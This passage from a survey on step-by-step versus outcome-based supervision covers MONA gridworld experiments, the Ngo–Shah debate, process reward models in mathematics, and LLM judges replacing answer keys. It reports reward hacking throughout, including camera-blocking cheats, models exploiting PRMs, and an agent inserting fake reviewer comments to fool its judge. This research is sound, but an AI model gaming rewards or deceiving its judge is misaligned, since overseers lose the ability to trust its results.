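The exact approval in this experiment came from a complete solution to the task. A judge with that knowledge could tell the agent what to do, so the theory predicts no loss of capability.

### A learned judge in the same gridworld

Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, replaced the exact judge with a learned one made of two simple statistical classifiers. Their inputs were the time, the situation and the agent's action. One estimated the probability that the agent was behaving as intended, and the other the probability that it was cheating. The approval was the first probability minus the second.

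The table compares Heath's best result with two earlier ones, for ordinary training and exact approval. The earlier figures come from data that Farquhar and colleagues released, and Heath did not retrain those agents.

| Training | Cheated | Behaved as intended | Did neither | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% | 0.7% | About 1,000,000 |
| MONA with exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% | 0.1% | About 1,000,000 |
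| MONA with Heath's best learned judge | 0.0% | 11.9% | About 88% | 1,536 |

The learned judge appears to have reduced intended behaviour by 88 percentage points, but the agent trained with it had only 1,536 steps of training, about 650 times fewer than the million in the comparison. An agent that fails to push in a box uses all 50 steps of an episode, so 1,536 steps allow only about 30 failed episodes, while a million allow 20,000. The agent had barely begun to learn, with an average true reward of −0.363, compared with −0.5 for an agent that wandered around without ever scoring.

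The result could therefore mean either that the classifiers were too crude to guide the agent, or that they were good enough but training was too short for them to have an effect. Training with exact approval for 1,536 steps, or with the learned judge for a million, would help to distinguish these explanations.

Heath is equally cautious about the absence of cheating, since an agent that can't push one box into the hole is unlikely to block the camera and push in two. Most of the experiments were also single runs, and results can vary between runs with the same settings. The pilot provides code for studying imperfect judges, but not yet an estimate of how much capability is lost by using one.

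### Ngo's objection

In 2020, several years before these experiments, the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that training of this kind would be a serious handicap, because a judge has to understand why an action will work to approve it in advance, but only has to recognise a good result to reward it afterwards. He thought that approving each of AlphaGo's moves in advance would have set the program back by years or decades. The same problem arises when an agent sends an email and its supervisor can't tell whether that was a good idea. Under ordinary training, the supervisor can give no reward at first, wait for the reply and reward the agent then. With a horizon of one, the supervisor has to decide immediately.

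Ngo also doubted that the short horizon brings a safety benefit of its own, because anyone can convert approval into a reward for ordinary training. If M(s, a) is the judge's approval of action a in situation s, the equivalent reward is

R = M(s, a) − γ × (the highest approval available in the next situation)

In the invoice example, the judge gives plan A 0.6 and plan B 0.34. After plan B, the judge would give 0.9 for doing the follow-up well. Without discounting, choosing plan B earns 0.34 − 0.9 = −0.56, and doing the follow-up well then earns 0.9, for a total of 0.34. That is still less than plan A's 0.6, even though training now adds up rewards over the whole episode. Summing advantages favored plan B because a good follow-up earned extra credit, but here the follow-up's reward only cancels the earlier deduction.

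The same judgements can therefore produce the same behaviour at either horizon. Ngo concluded that ordinary training could do whatever short-horizon training does, and could also correct the judge's mistakes once the results are known. A supervisor could judge a speech after hearing the audience's reaction, or a business idea after someone has tried it.

He also argued that any judge good enough to train a capable agent would be open to manipulation. Suppose an agent writes a novel one paragraph at a time and plans to fill the book with propaganda. To predict from the first paragraph whether the novel will be a bestseller, the judge has to imagine the rest, and the imagined propaganda may influence the judge. If the judge imagines the book too vaguely to be influenced, Ngo thought, its imagination would also be too vague to supervise work such as building a rocket, where success depends on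 choosing the right nuts and bolts months in advance.

He allowed some exceptions. An agent that only proposes ideas, such as scientific theories, loses less because its proposals don't depend on a long series of actions. Plans that take decades require forecasts under any method, since nobody can wait that long to give a reward. If ordinary training turned out to be bad at identifying which earlier action deserved credit, a judge who scored each action directly would be more competitive.

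Shah, who later worked on MONA, agreed in his reply to Ngo that approval is a significant handicap if people can specify the right reward. But he thought that they usually can't, and that errors in a reward are more dangerous than errors in approval. In a well-known example, an agent in a boat-racing game learned to go round in circles collecting points, which a person judging each action would not have approved. Ngo answered that a person watching closely could also have corrected an ordinary reward.

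Shah responded to the problem of AlphaGo by proposing a judge more capable than the agent. The judge, for instance a person assisted by several copies of the model, could use much more time and resources than the trained agent. The agent could then exceed human ability without exceeding the judge's. Ngo doubted that even such a judge could do well without looking at results. They largely agreed that their disagreement was about whether a judge can approve of an action for any reason other than its expected consequences. Shah thought a sufficiently capable judge could, since people often choose well by habit and rules of thumb without predicting what will happen.

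The MONA experiments support Shah's point that outcome rewards can mislead. One also supports Ngo's worry about manipulation, because cheating returned when the judge based its approval on a simulation of what would happen next. But none tests his claim about lost capability. In the programming and loan tasks, the judge only had to check whether tests were correct or whether a summary mentioned nationality, which takes little foresight. In the gridworld, the researchers calculated perfect foresight from the solution. A test of the claim would need a long task with a reliable measure of success and a judge who has to forecast which actions will help.

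No published work appears to test MONA on a task like that. In the discussion of the blog post by Farquhar and colleagues, Shah wrote that the team had first tried more realistic settings but struggled to get even ordinary multi-step reinforcement learning to work on language models. He expected this to be easier by 2025, but the core team had moved on.

Shah would expect an agent booking a restaurant table on a computer to waste some steps but still get the table. The judge might carelessly approve a click on the "Menu" link, but it could see the history, so it would probably then approve going back and clicking "Book". Shah would also show the judge the immediate result of each click, to avoid simple errors. He did not predict how such an agent would compare with one trained on outcomes.

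The closest later result is more encouraging than Ngo's argument would suggest. *RLAnything* (2026) trained an agent to operate a computer through its graphical interface, using a reward model that scored each action and its influence on later steps. The agent received no reward from the human-written scripts that check whether a task is complete, yet it outperformed an agent trained on verifiable outcomes. The comparison doesn't test MONA, because it changes the source of the reward and doesn't isolate the effect of a short horizon. The same system also optimised the reward model, which may therefore have learned from past results what a judge using foresight alone would have to predict.

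## In mathematics, do scores for each step teach less than checking the final answer?

Mathematics benchmarks come with known answers, so they provide the reliable measure of success that the MONA experiments lacked. Several groups have trained models on step scores, on answer checks and on mixtures of the two while changing little else. Adding step scores to an answer check often helps a little. Replacing the answer check with step scores has produced results ranging from a clear gain to a collapse in accuracy, depending on where the scores come from and how training uses them.

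### The first comparisons

In 2022, Uesato and colleagues compared the two kinds of feedback on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. Their most outcome-based model was given five worked examples, then trained on its own attempts that reached the right answer. Their most process-based model learned to imitate the human-written solutions in the collection. Each model wrote 96 solutions to every test problem and gave the most common answer. The outcome-based model got 23.5 percent of the problems wrong, and the process-based model 22.3 percent. When a reward model helped choose the answer, the error rates were 16.6 and 14.8 percent.

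The models differed more in their reasoning. Even when a reward model chose each model's solutions, the answer-trained model made a mistake in 12.4 percent of the solutions that reached the right answer, compared with 3.8 percent for a model trained with a PRM. But of these two, only the PRM-trained model had started by imitating human solutions. Another model that imitated human solutions and then trained on final answers had a rate of 3.7 percent. Much of the apparent benefit of step feedback may therefore have come from the human examples.

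A more direct test of step scores as a reward compares models that all started by imitating human solutions and then trained for up to five rounds.

| Reward after imitation | Wrong answers, one attempt | Wrong answers, most common of 96 |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 41.1% | 22.3% |
| Final-answer check | 35.0% | 20.2% |
| Reward model trained on final answers | 31.2% | 17.8% |
| PRM, one step at a time | 34.4% | 17.6% |

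The PRM-trained model did slightly better than the one trained on the answer check, even though later scores could not affect how training treated a step. The competitiveness gap was −0.6 points with one attempt and −2.6 points with 96. But outcomes had shaped this PRM, which began as a copy of the reward model trained on final answers. The researchers then adjusted it with human labels for 1,560 solutions. They also kept whichever of the five rounds had the lowest answer error on the test problems, which would hide any later decline.

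The reward model trained on final answers judged steps well. Its predictions matched 85 percent of the human step labels, but only 77 percent of the answer labels it was trained on. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step is easier for a model than working out the answer. They caution that this may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step rarely leads to a right answer.

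In 2023, *Let's Verify Step by Step* reported a clear advantage for step labels on MATH, a set of harder, competition-style problems. People labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions, and OpenAI trained a process reward model (PRM) on the labels. The labellers knew the final answers but did not have reference solutions. When the PRM chose among many solutions to each of 500 test problems, it picked a correct one 78.2 percent of the time. On 234 questions from recent science exams and mathematics competitions, with 100 solutions to choose from, the PRM was right 72.9 percent of the time, compared with 63.8 percent for a reward model trained on final answers and 61.3 percent for a majority vote.

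The two reward models had trained on different solutions, so the researchers also ran a controlled comparison. They used the large PRM in place of human labellers and trained smaller reward models on identical solutions, with either step labels or answer labels. Step labels gave better results at every amount of data. A small number of step labels also performed about as well as a large number of answer labels, which may explain the near tie on GSM8K.

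An "alignment tax" is the performance a developer gives up by using a safer method. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) described process supervision as having a negative alignment tax, "at least in the math domain", because the method OpenAI considered safer also performed better.

However, the model that wrote the solutions never trained on these scores. The researchers kept it fixed and tested only how well each reward model could choose among its finished solutions. The announcement says OpenAI trained a model by "rewarding each correct step of reasoning", which is easy to mistake for a description of reinforcement learning, but the paper deliberately leaves reinforcement learning to later work. The negative tax therefore applies to selecting solutions and is not direct evidence about what an agent learns from step scores.

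### Labelling steps without people

Human step labels are expensive, so most later PRMs learned from finished attempts, like the one in *Math-Shepherd*. *VisualPRM* (2025) applied the same method to problems with images, completing the solution 16 times from each of about 2 million steps. *MM-PRM* (2025) describes tree search, which organises the completions into branching solutions, as the most effective recent version of the method.

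Labels made this way differ from human ones because, as *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) points out, they estimate the chance of eventual success, not whether the current step is correct. If a line contains an error, but the model corrects it and reaches the right answer in six of eight completions, the line is labeled 6/8. A correct line in a harder problem may be labeled only 1/8 because the model rarely reaches the right answer from there. The label depends on the ability of the model that writes the completions, just as the judge's value for plan B depended on who would carry out the follow-up.

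Human labels have a different weakness. Uesato and colleagues used a scheme that counts every step after the first major mistake as incorrect. A solution that makes such a mistake and then corrects it would therefore score badly, even if its final answer is right. An answer check would give that solution full reward, and labels based on completions from its later steps would probably be high too. A PRM trained on human labels of this kind could discourage a model from learning to correct itself.

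Other methods don't use the completions. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a judge marks every step and then predicts whether the whole solution is correct. Training rewards only the final prediction, but checking the steps properly can make that prediction more accurate, so the step marks improve too. *LeanPRM* (2026) uses step labels from Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs, to train a judge that reads only ordinary language. These labels don't depend on human opinion or a final answer.

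### Why a good selector can be a bad reward

A PRM choosing among finished solutions only has to rank a fixed model's output. During reinforcement learning, the model changes in response to the PRM's scores and starts to write solutions unlike those the PRM was trained on.

Suppose a PRM ranks solutions perfectly except for one kind of wrong solution, which it scores above everything else. The model writes that kind once in 10,000 attempts. If the PRM picks the best of 100 solutions, the chance that a bad one is among them is

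1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.01

so the fault costs at most about one percentage point of accuracy. A training run with 100,000 attempts would contain about ten such solutions even if their frequency never changed. But each one earns an unusually high reward, which makes the next more likely, and they may eventually become most of what the model writes.

Combining the step scores can also cause problems. If a PRM gives 0.9 to each of ten steps, they add up to 9. Splitting every step in two could raise the total to 18 without improving the reasoning. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains that summing imperfect scores also accumulates their errors, so a model can get a high total from a few steps with mistakenly high scores. A method called PURE instead uses the lowest score in the solution, which stays at 0.9 however finely the model divides its steps, though it still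 adds a check of the final answer.

A PRM can also undervalue good solutions. Agrawal and colleagues compared a Qwen PRM's scores with answer keys on three collections of problems. The scores matched correctness fairly well on MATH-500, the 500-problem test set from *Let's Verify Step by Step*, but many correct solutions to problems in harder collections got low scores. A model trained on those scores would learn to avoid some correct solutions.

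### DeepSeek's decision

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning models by checking their final answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, a model trained by reinforcement learning without first imitating worked solutions. Fixed rules set its reward by comparing its answers with a key, running its programs on test cases and checking its format. Over 10,400 training steps, its accuracy on AIME 2024, a difficult school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent.

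DeepSeek did not use neural reward models for reasoning tasks, either to score answers or to score steps. The main reason its paper gives is that they "are susceptible to reward hacking during large-scale reinforcement learning". The paper adds that retraining them "necessitates substantial computational resources" and complicates training. Retraining matters because a model that scores steps accurately at first may become inaccurate as the agent changes.

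The researchers did use reward models to make R1 more helpful and less harmful, where they had no answer key. But in a later stage of 1,700 steps, they used preference-based rewards only in the last 400, because longer training on them could lead to reward hacking.

They also suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model could discover. R1-Zero's solutions grew longer during training, and it increasingly checked its own work and tried alternative approaches. In one solution, it wrote "Wait, wait" and re-examined its steps. Labels based on the first mistake could penalise this kind of solution. The results show that checking the final answer is enough to teach such behaviour, but without a PRM-trained counterpart to R1-Zero, they don't show that a PRM would have prevented it.

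### Adding step scores to an answer check

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, addressed the retraining problem with a method called PRIME. It uses an "implicit" PRM, which earlier work, *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024), had tested by choosing among finished solutions. The PRM is a second copy of the language model, and the reward for each token is

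β × ln(probability under the PRM / probability under the original model)

With the β of 0.05 used in the experiments, a token receives a reward of about 0.035 if the PRM assigns it twice the probability that the original model does. The token rewards add up to a score for the whole solution, and training adjusts the PRM so that this score is high for correct solutions and low for incorrect ones. The PRM can therefore score every token without anyone labelling individual steps.

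PRIME updates the PRM on the agent's latest attempts and adds the PRM's token rewards to the reward from the answer check. Outcomes therefore affect the reward through both the answer check and the PRM.

Cui and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics and programming. After 240 training steps, its average accuracy on seven benchmarks was 41.0 percent with PRIME. They report 36.9 percent with the outcome reward alone, but the seven scores they list for that model average 38.1, so the gain was either 4.1 or 2.9 points. On the five mathematics benchmarks, the average was 45.7 percent with PRIME and 42.4 percent with the outcome reward alone. PRIME was still ahead in a longer run of 800 steps, by a reported 3.7 percent.

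Each training step took 680 seconds with PRIME and 531 without it. But PRIME needed 40 percent as many steps to reach the same reward, so it took about half as long overall.

Cui and colleagues needed to keep updating the PRM as the agent changed. They also tried a PRM that they had first trained on 500,000 extra examples. When they kept it fixed, its accuracy started high but fell as the agent changed, while the accuracy of the updated PRMs rose. The fixed PRM also produced a worse agent than the same PRM did when they kept updating it.

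Mixing step scores with the answer check can backfire. *Save the Good Prefix* (2026) describes a common recipe that rewards a weighted combination of a solution's average step score and its correctness. In *Beyond Correctness* (2025), a model trained on such a mixture learned to write long, repetitive solutions because easy steps raised its average score. When the researchers used the step scores only to filter which attempts the model trained on, it did better than with the answer check alone.

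*Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses the answer check to constrain the PRM. It adjusts the step scores of incorrect solutions to remove the PRM's general bias in their favour, while keeping the differences between the scores. This improved accuracy on several mathematics benchmarks. In further tests, the gains came from the adjustment and from giving inconsistent scores less weight, not merely from adding step scores.

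### Replacing the answer check

Agrawal and colleagues' method, VeriGate, uses a PRM only when every attempt at a problem fails. If any attempt succeeds, training relies on the answer check alone. Before training, a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters failed every attempt on 45.6 percent of the MATH training problems, so the PRM was needed for many of them.

The researchers compared VeriGate with training on the answer check alone and training on the PRM alone, which they did in two ways. One multiplied a solution's step scores into a single reward. The other credited each step with its own score and all later scores, as VeriGate does. They trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model for 900 steps and tested it on six mathematics benchmarks. Average accuracy was 24.8 percent with the answer check, 10.0 percent with the multiplied scores, 21.7 percent with step-by-step credit and 27.8 percent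 with VeriGate.

The gap for the same PRM was therefore about 15 points or 3 points, depending on how training used its scores. The choice of PRM also mattered. With multiplied scores, the weaker *Math-Shepherd* PRM unexpectedly led to higher accuracy on MATH-500 than the Qwen PRM, at 36.2 percent compared with 14.2 percent.

VeriGate raised the small model's accuracy by an average of 3.0 percentage points. Agrawal and colleagues report an improvement of about 20 percent because they average the relative gains on each benchmark. Most of the 3.0-point gain comes from one benchmark, AMC, where accuracy rose from 15.1 to 27.7 percent. Dr. GRPO, a corrected version of the same training algorithm that uses only the answer check, averaged 26.6 percent across the benchmarks, so more than half of the average gain was available without a PRM.

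A 7-billion-parameter model trained for 800 steps averaged 42.0 percent with the answer check, 40.9 with multiplied scores and 43.6 with VeriGate. These results don't show that larger agents lose less, because the researchers updated all of the small model's parameters but only a small set of added ones in the larger model. That difference may have limited how far the larger model could adapt to the PRM's faults.

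The answer check did worse than the PRM when there were almost no correct answers to reward. Agrawal and colleagues collected 2,969 MATH problems on which the small model still failed every attempt after one pass of ordinary training, and trained a model on those problems alone. Accuracy on MATH-500 was 20.0 percent with the answer check and 36.4 percent with the PRM. Both are below the 39.8 percent reached by training on the full set with the answer check. Part of the gap between the two methods may be damage from the answer check, as the researchers warn that training on problems with no successful attempts can make a model unlearn what it knew.

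*rePIRL* (2026) infers a PRM from an expert's solutions and normally combines it with an answer check. Without the answer check, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model still improved by 13.6 percent on MATH-500 over its starting point. This model, too, evidently learned from step scores alone, but its gain doesn't show whether it would have learned more from an answer check.

*Reward Granularity in RLVR* (Palandye, Glick and Kaul, 2026) has the largest reported advantage for step rewards on a full training set. They trained a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters on GSM8K for 580 steps. It reached 63.7 percent accuracy with step rewards and 53.8 percent with the answer check. Mixtures of the two that gave the step reward a weight of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 reached 61.1, 57.4 and 49.3 percent, respectively.

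But the step reward in this experiment came from a program that compared the calculations in each solution with those in the reference solution, not from a judge's predictions. The results suggest that a small model learns faster when its work is checked against a more detailed answer key. They come from single runs, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

In the paper's tests on 45 questions, 22 percent of the step-trained model's solutions were logically well formed, compared with 40 percent for the model trained on answers. The abstract nevertheless describes the step-trained model's reasoning as more valid. That model also wrote much longer solutions, with some repeated steps.

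### What separates the gains from the losses

The table lists the comparisons that share a training recipe. "Step reward alone" means that training did not also use an answer check.

| Comparison | Accuracy on | Answer check alone | Step reward alone | Both | Outcomes in the step reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uesato and colleagues, 70B, up to 5 rounds | GSM8K, one attempt | 65.0% | 65.6% | Not tested | Yes, through the PRM's training |
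| Cui and colleagues, 7B, 240 steps | Seven benchmarks | 36.9% or 38.1% | Not tested | 41.0% | Yes, through constant updates |
| Agrawal and colleagues, 1.5B, 900 steps | MATH-500 | 39.8% | 14.2% or 34.0% | 41.6% | None added during training |
| Agrawal and colleagues, 7B, 800 steps | MATH-500 | 61.7% | 61.0% | 62.3% | None added during training |
| Agrawal and colleagues, 1.5B, hardest problems only | MATH-500 | 20.0% | 36.4% | 35.0% | None added during training |
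| Palandye and colleagues, 0.5B, 580 steps | GSM8K | 53.8% | 63.7% | 49.3% to 61.1% | Yes, through the reference solution |

In the two comparisons where a fixed PRM replaced the answer check on the full MATH training set, the step scores did worse. In other comparisons, step rewards matched or beat the answer check when outcomes or reference solutions had shaped them, or when the problems were so hard that the answer check rarely rewarded anything. Adding step rewards to the answer check helped when the answer check still controlled which solutions training favoured, but could do harm when the two were simply mixed.

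The losses do not show how much an agent misses because its judge fails to predict which solutions will work. When Agrawal and colleagues trained the small model on multiplied scores, those scores rose quickly while the number of correct answers stayed nearly flat. This indicates that the model was exploiting the PRM, which can lower accuracy even if the PRM scores every good solution highly. Researchers could measure the loss from poor prediction by taking the problems that only the answer-trained model solves and checking whether the PRM gives its correct solutions low scores. The low scores for correct solutions on the harder collections suggest that some loss of this kind is likely, but they do not show how large it is.

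## How large is the gap when a judge replaces the answer key?

Most comparisons of step scores with answer checks change more than the source of the reward. In a cleaner design, researchers train two copies of a model on the same problems with the same recipe, using an answer key to reward one and a judge without access to the key to reward the other. The competitiveness gap is the difference in their accuracy on new problems.

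Whether a gap is large depends on how much there was to learn. Two points matter little if training on the key adds 40 points, and a great deal if it adds three. It therefore helps to divide the gap by the gain:

share of the gain lost = (accuracy with the key − accuracy with the judge) / (accuracy with the key − accuracy before training)

### A judge weaker than the agent

Kenton and colleagues chose a judge that the agent would soon overtake, because they expect developers to supervise new models with older ones. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stayed fixed while the agent, a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, trained on half of a private set of AIME-style problems. The researchers held back the other half.

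At the peak, the agent scored 77.3 percent when trained on the answer key and 72.6 percent when trained on the judge's votes, a gap of 4.7 points. It began slightly below the judge's own score of 66.7 percent, so training on the key added a little more than 10.6 points and training on the judge's votes added a little more than 5.9. The agent therefore lost at most about 44 percent of the available gain when the judge replaced the key, but it still became clearly better at the problems than the judge.

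Even when the researchers told the agent to give convincing wrong answers, training with the judge's votes brought accuracy back up to a similar peak. They suspect the agent could win votes more easily by solving a problem than by defending a wrong answer.

The exact size of the gap is uncertain because the researchers ran the judge-only training three times but the answer-key training only once. Their 95 percent lower bounds for the two peaks are 71.7 and 75.9 percent. These bounds are probably too tight because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

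### What happens after the peak

Measuring the gap at peak accuracy understates the practical loss. With the answer key, accuracy on held-out problems rose and then levelled off, so the exact stopping point mattered little. Accuracy peaked and then fell when the judge alone gave the reward, even though the reward kept rising. Finding that peak required an answer key, and a developer who had a full one would have little reason to use a judge.

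To track the judge's reliability, Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a judge that is always right and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. If the judge accepts a right answers and c wrong ones, and rejects b wrong answers and d right ones, the coefficient is

(ab − cd) / √((a + c)(a + d)(b + c)(b + d))

If an agent gives 100 answers, 70 of them right, and a judge accepts 65 of the right answers and 10 of the wrong ones, the judge's coefficient is 0.63. If the agent then learns to make wrong answers more convincing, the judge might accept 68 right answers and 25 wrong ones. The judge would then accept 93 percent of the answers instead of 75 percent, but accuracy would still be 70 percent and the coefficient would fall to 0.25.

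In the experiment, the coefficient fell steadily under the judge alone. The agent learned to add comments in the voice of the judge or an imagined critic, as if someone had already checked the solution. By 30 percent of the way through training, it did this about 90 percent of the time, and by 60 percent of the way, it did so almost always. The judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. Kenton and colleagues report in a blog post about the work that in every set-up they tried, an agent trained directly on a judge's scores learned to exploit the judge. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* warns similarly about judges without special training for the task.

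Checking the reward on held-out problems would not have revealed the trouble. Under the answer key, the agent earned much more reward on training problems than on held-out ones, which suggests that some of what it learned applied only to the training set. Under the judge, the two rewards were closer together. Kenton and colleagues suggest that this is because the same trick may fool the judge on almost any problem, whereas mathematical skills are more specific to particular kinds of problem. An agent that learns such a trick in training would then fool the judge on held-out problems too.

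A smaller experiment shows how much training length can matter. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, on the GSM8K word problems, with the current version of the model judging its own solutions. After each solution, the researchers asked it whether the answer was correct, and the reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to "Yes". In a short run, accuracy rose from about 30 percent to over 90 percent and closely tracked the accuracy of a copy trained on the answer key. The result held across six trials.

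When the researchers trained the agent for much longer, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The agent had started repeating its final answer and asserting that no other conclusion was possible. Averaging the scores of four different models made the reward smoother but did not prevent the collapse, because the agent found wording that most of the models accepted.

Giving the judge a few known answers helped much more. When Rentschler and Roberts showed it the correct answers to 10 percent of the training problems, accuracy stayed stable. With only 1 percent, accuracy declined slightly. A developer who can check a small sample of the work may therefore avoid much of the late loss in accuracy, although the result comes from a single small model on easy problems.

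### Adding a critic

Kenton and colleagues tried to keep the judge reliable without an answer key. In debate, the model learns to act as both solver and critic, and the judge reads the solution and the critique before voting. If a fraction r of the votes favours the solver, the solver's reward is r and the critic's is 1 − r. The critic is needed only in training, and the deployed model gives just the solver's first answer.

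Debate reached a peak accuracy of 74.7 percent, recovering 45 percent of the gap. The remaining 2.6 points are at most about 24 percent of the gain from training on the answer key. The 45 percent figure is sensitive to the result of the single answer-key run. If the true peak with the key were at its lower bound of 75.9 percent, debate would have recovered about 66 percent of the gap.

Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important than the higher peak. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak and the judge remained reliable for much longer. Slower training could explain some of this stability, because the debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate and spent only about half of each batch on solutions. But slower training alone would not obviously explain the higher peak.

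Debate worked only when the researchers limited the length of the critic's arguments. Without a word limit, the critiques grew longer until the critic won on almost every problem, and accuracy collapsed. The judge seemed to prefer longer arguments whether or not they were sound. Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words all prevented the collapse and led to similar peak accuracy. But a short critique may leave no room to explain a subtle error, so the limit could also cause the judge to miss some mistakes.

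The researchers also weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its visible response to fewer than 50 words. The agent then exploited the judge sooner. Adding one critique helped, and letting the solver reply to it helped more, bringing accuracy close to that under the normal judge with a single critique. The reply had made no difference with the normal judge, which was already performing well.

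Under the weakened judge, the critic often invented quotations or falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem, and the solver's replies used capital letters and accusations. The solutions still improved, so this behavior may be acceptable if a developer keeps only the first answer, but it gives little reason to trust the critic.

Another test suggests that some of the remaining loss comes from the difficulty of persuading the judge. The researchers used the answer key to train a critic to say whether solutions were right, and it became accurate. But a critic rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict improved only slowly. They suggest that the judge's votes were too noisy to learn from, or that the judge changed its verdict too rarely.

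Simpler changes did not help. When the judge was asked to choose the better of two solutions, the agent learned to exploit the judge faster. Requiring short, numbered steps, which should have made solutions easier to check, lowered the peak and made the later decline worse.

### A judge much larger than the agent

*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) found almost no gap when the judge was about 15 times the size of the agent. The agent, Qwen3-1.7B, trained for 100 steps on 5,584 problems from the MATH dataset. The 26-billion-parameter judge was a Qwen language model with an added component that outputs a probability for each option in a multiple-choice question. Agnihotri and Kapoor work for FuturixAI, which built the judge.

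For each solution, the judge chose between "correct" and "incorrect". The researchers asked the question with the options in both orders and averaged the results, because language models can favour an option for its position. They then calibrated the judge, which means adjusting its scores so that, for example, about 80 percent of the answers scored 0.8 are right. If p is the judge's original probability and r the reward, the adjustment was

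ln(r / (1 − r)) = 1.036 × ln(p / (1 − p)) − 0.556

An original score of 0.8 becomes a reward of about 0.71. The adjustment changes how far apart two answers' scores are, but never which answer scores higher. To choose its two constants, the researchers marked 1,024 solutions by other models against an answer key. Outcomes therefore had a small influence before training but did not influence the rewards during it.

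The researchers also trained a copy of the agent with rewards decided by coin flips. Others had found that Qwen models can improve at mathematics even with random rewards, so a rise in accuracy doesn't prove that the judge taught the agent anything. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500, averaged over four attempts at each problem.

| Reward | Accuracy | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 72.2% | – |
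| Coin flip | 72.8% | 0.65 points |
| Ordinary judge | 75.5% | 3.35 points |
| FuturixAI's judge | 76.8% | 4.65 points |
| Answer key | 76.9% | 4.75 points |

Random rewards explain little of the gain. The gap between FuturixAI's judge and the answer key is 0.1 points, or 2 percent of the gain. Its 95 percent interval runs from −1.5 to 1.75 points, and the upper end would be 37 percent of the gain, so the experiment doesn't rule out a meaningful loss. The interval also leaves out differences between training runs, because the researchers ran each reward only once. Testing one saved model twice gave 74.85 and 73.90 percent, a larger difference than the gap itself.

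The two copies' solutions also grew by similar amounts, from an average of 837 tokens to about 1,050, while solutions from the copies trained on coin flips and by the ordinary judge barely changed in length. FuturixAI's judge gave average rewards slightly below the agent's true accuracy throughout training. There was no sign that the agent had learned to exploit the judge within 100 steps.

The ordinary judge used the same underlying Qwen model, but its score came from the probability that the model would write the letter for "correct" next. The researchers calibrated its scores in the same way, with the same 1,024 solutions, but the calibration worked less well on the agent's answers. When they grouped those answers by score, the typical difference between a group's average score and its true accuracy was 0.141, against 0.074 for FuturixAI's judge. The agent trained by the ordinary judge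 finished 1.3 points lower, but that difference could be chance, so the experiment doesn't establish that better calibration produces a better agent.

The rewards may have led to such similar results partly because the agent could learn little from many of the problems. In 57 percent of the groups of eight attempts, the agent was either right every time or wrong every time. The answer key provided no signal in those groups, and the judges provided very little.

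### When most answers are wrong

Agnihotri and Kapoor then trained new copies for 50 steps on the 1,758 problems that the agent had solved at most three times in eight attempts. Accuracy on MATH-500 reached 75.3 percent with the answer key and 74.1 percent with FuturixAI's judge. The 1.2-point gap is 39 percent of the gain from training on the key. This gap could also be due to chance, since its interval runs from −0.5 to 2.9 points. The researchers still consider the shortfall real, partly because the judge-trained copy also did worse on the training problems. Near the end of training, it solved 19.6 percent of them, compared with 23.0 percent for the copy trained on the key.

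They attribute the shortfall to overconfidence. The judge gave the agent's answers an average 28 percent chance of being right, but only 17 percent were. One likely cause is that the adjustment was set using an easier mix of answers, 36 percent of which were right. If the judge recognises right and wrong answers equally well in both collections, an answer that should score 0.5 when 36 percent are right should score only about 0.27 when 17 percent are right.

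Overestimating every answer by the same amount would do no harm, because training subtracts each group's average reward. But the judge also separated right from wrong answers less sharply than the key did. Right answers averaged 0.73 and wrong ones 0.41, where the key gives 1 and 0. This smaller gap can give score differences unrelated to correctness more influence on what the agent learns.

Overconfidence may explain only part of the gap. In this experiment, the judge's reward also gave partial credit for the solution steps before the first error, which it had not done on the full set. Accuracy was still rising when training stopped. After 25 training steps, the judge-trained copy had barely improved, at 72.3 percent, while the copy trained on the key had reached 75.0 percent. More training might have closed some of the gap.

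### Why the gaps differ

The table puts the main comparisons side by side.

| Comparison | Judge | Before training | With the judge | With the key | Gap in points | Share of the gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenton and colleagues, peak | Weaker than the agent after early training | Just under 66.7% | 72.6% | 77.3% | 4.7 | At most 44% |
| The same, with a critic | The same | Just under 66.7% | 74.7% | 77.3% | 2.6 | At most 24% |
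| Agnihotri and Kapoor, 100 steps | About 15 times the agent's size | 72.2% | 76.8% | 76.9% | 0.1 | 2% |
| Agnihotri and Kapoor, hard problems, 50 steps | The same | 72.2% | 74.1% | 75.3% | 1.2 | 39% |
| Rentschler and Roberts, short run | The agent itself | About 30% | Over 90% | Over 90% | Near zero | Near zero |

The gap in points was largest with the judge that the agent overtook, which might suggest that the gap depends on how capable the judge is relative to the agent. But Rentschler and Roberts found almost no gap in a short run with a judge exactly as capable as the agent. Their problems were much easier, though, and their model's accuracy tripled so quickly that it may mostly have been learning to use skills it already had.

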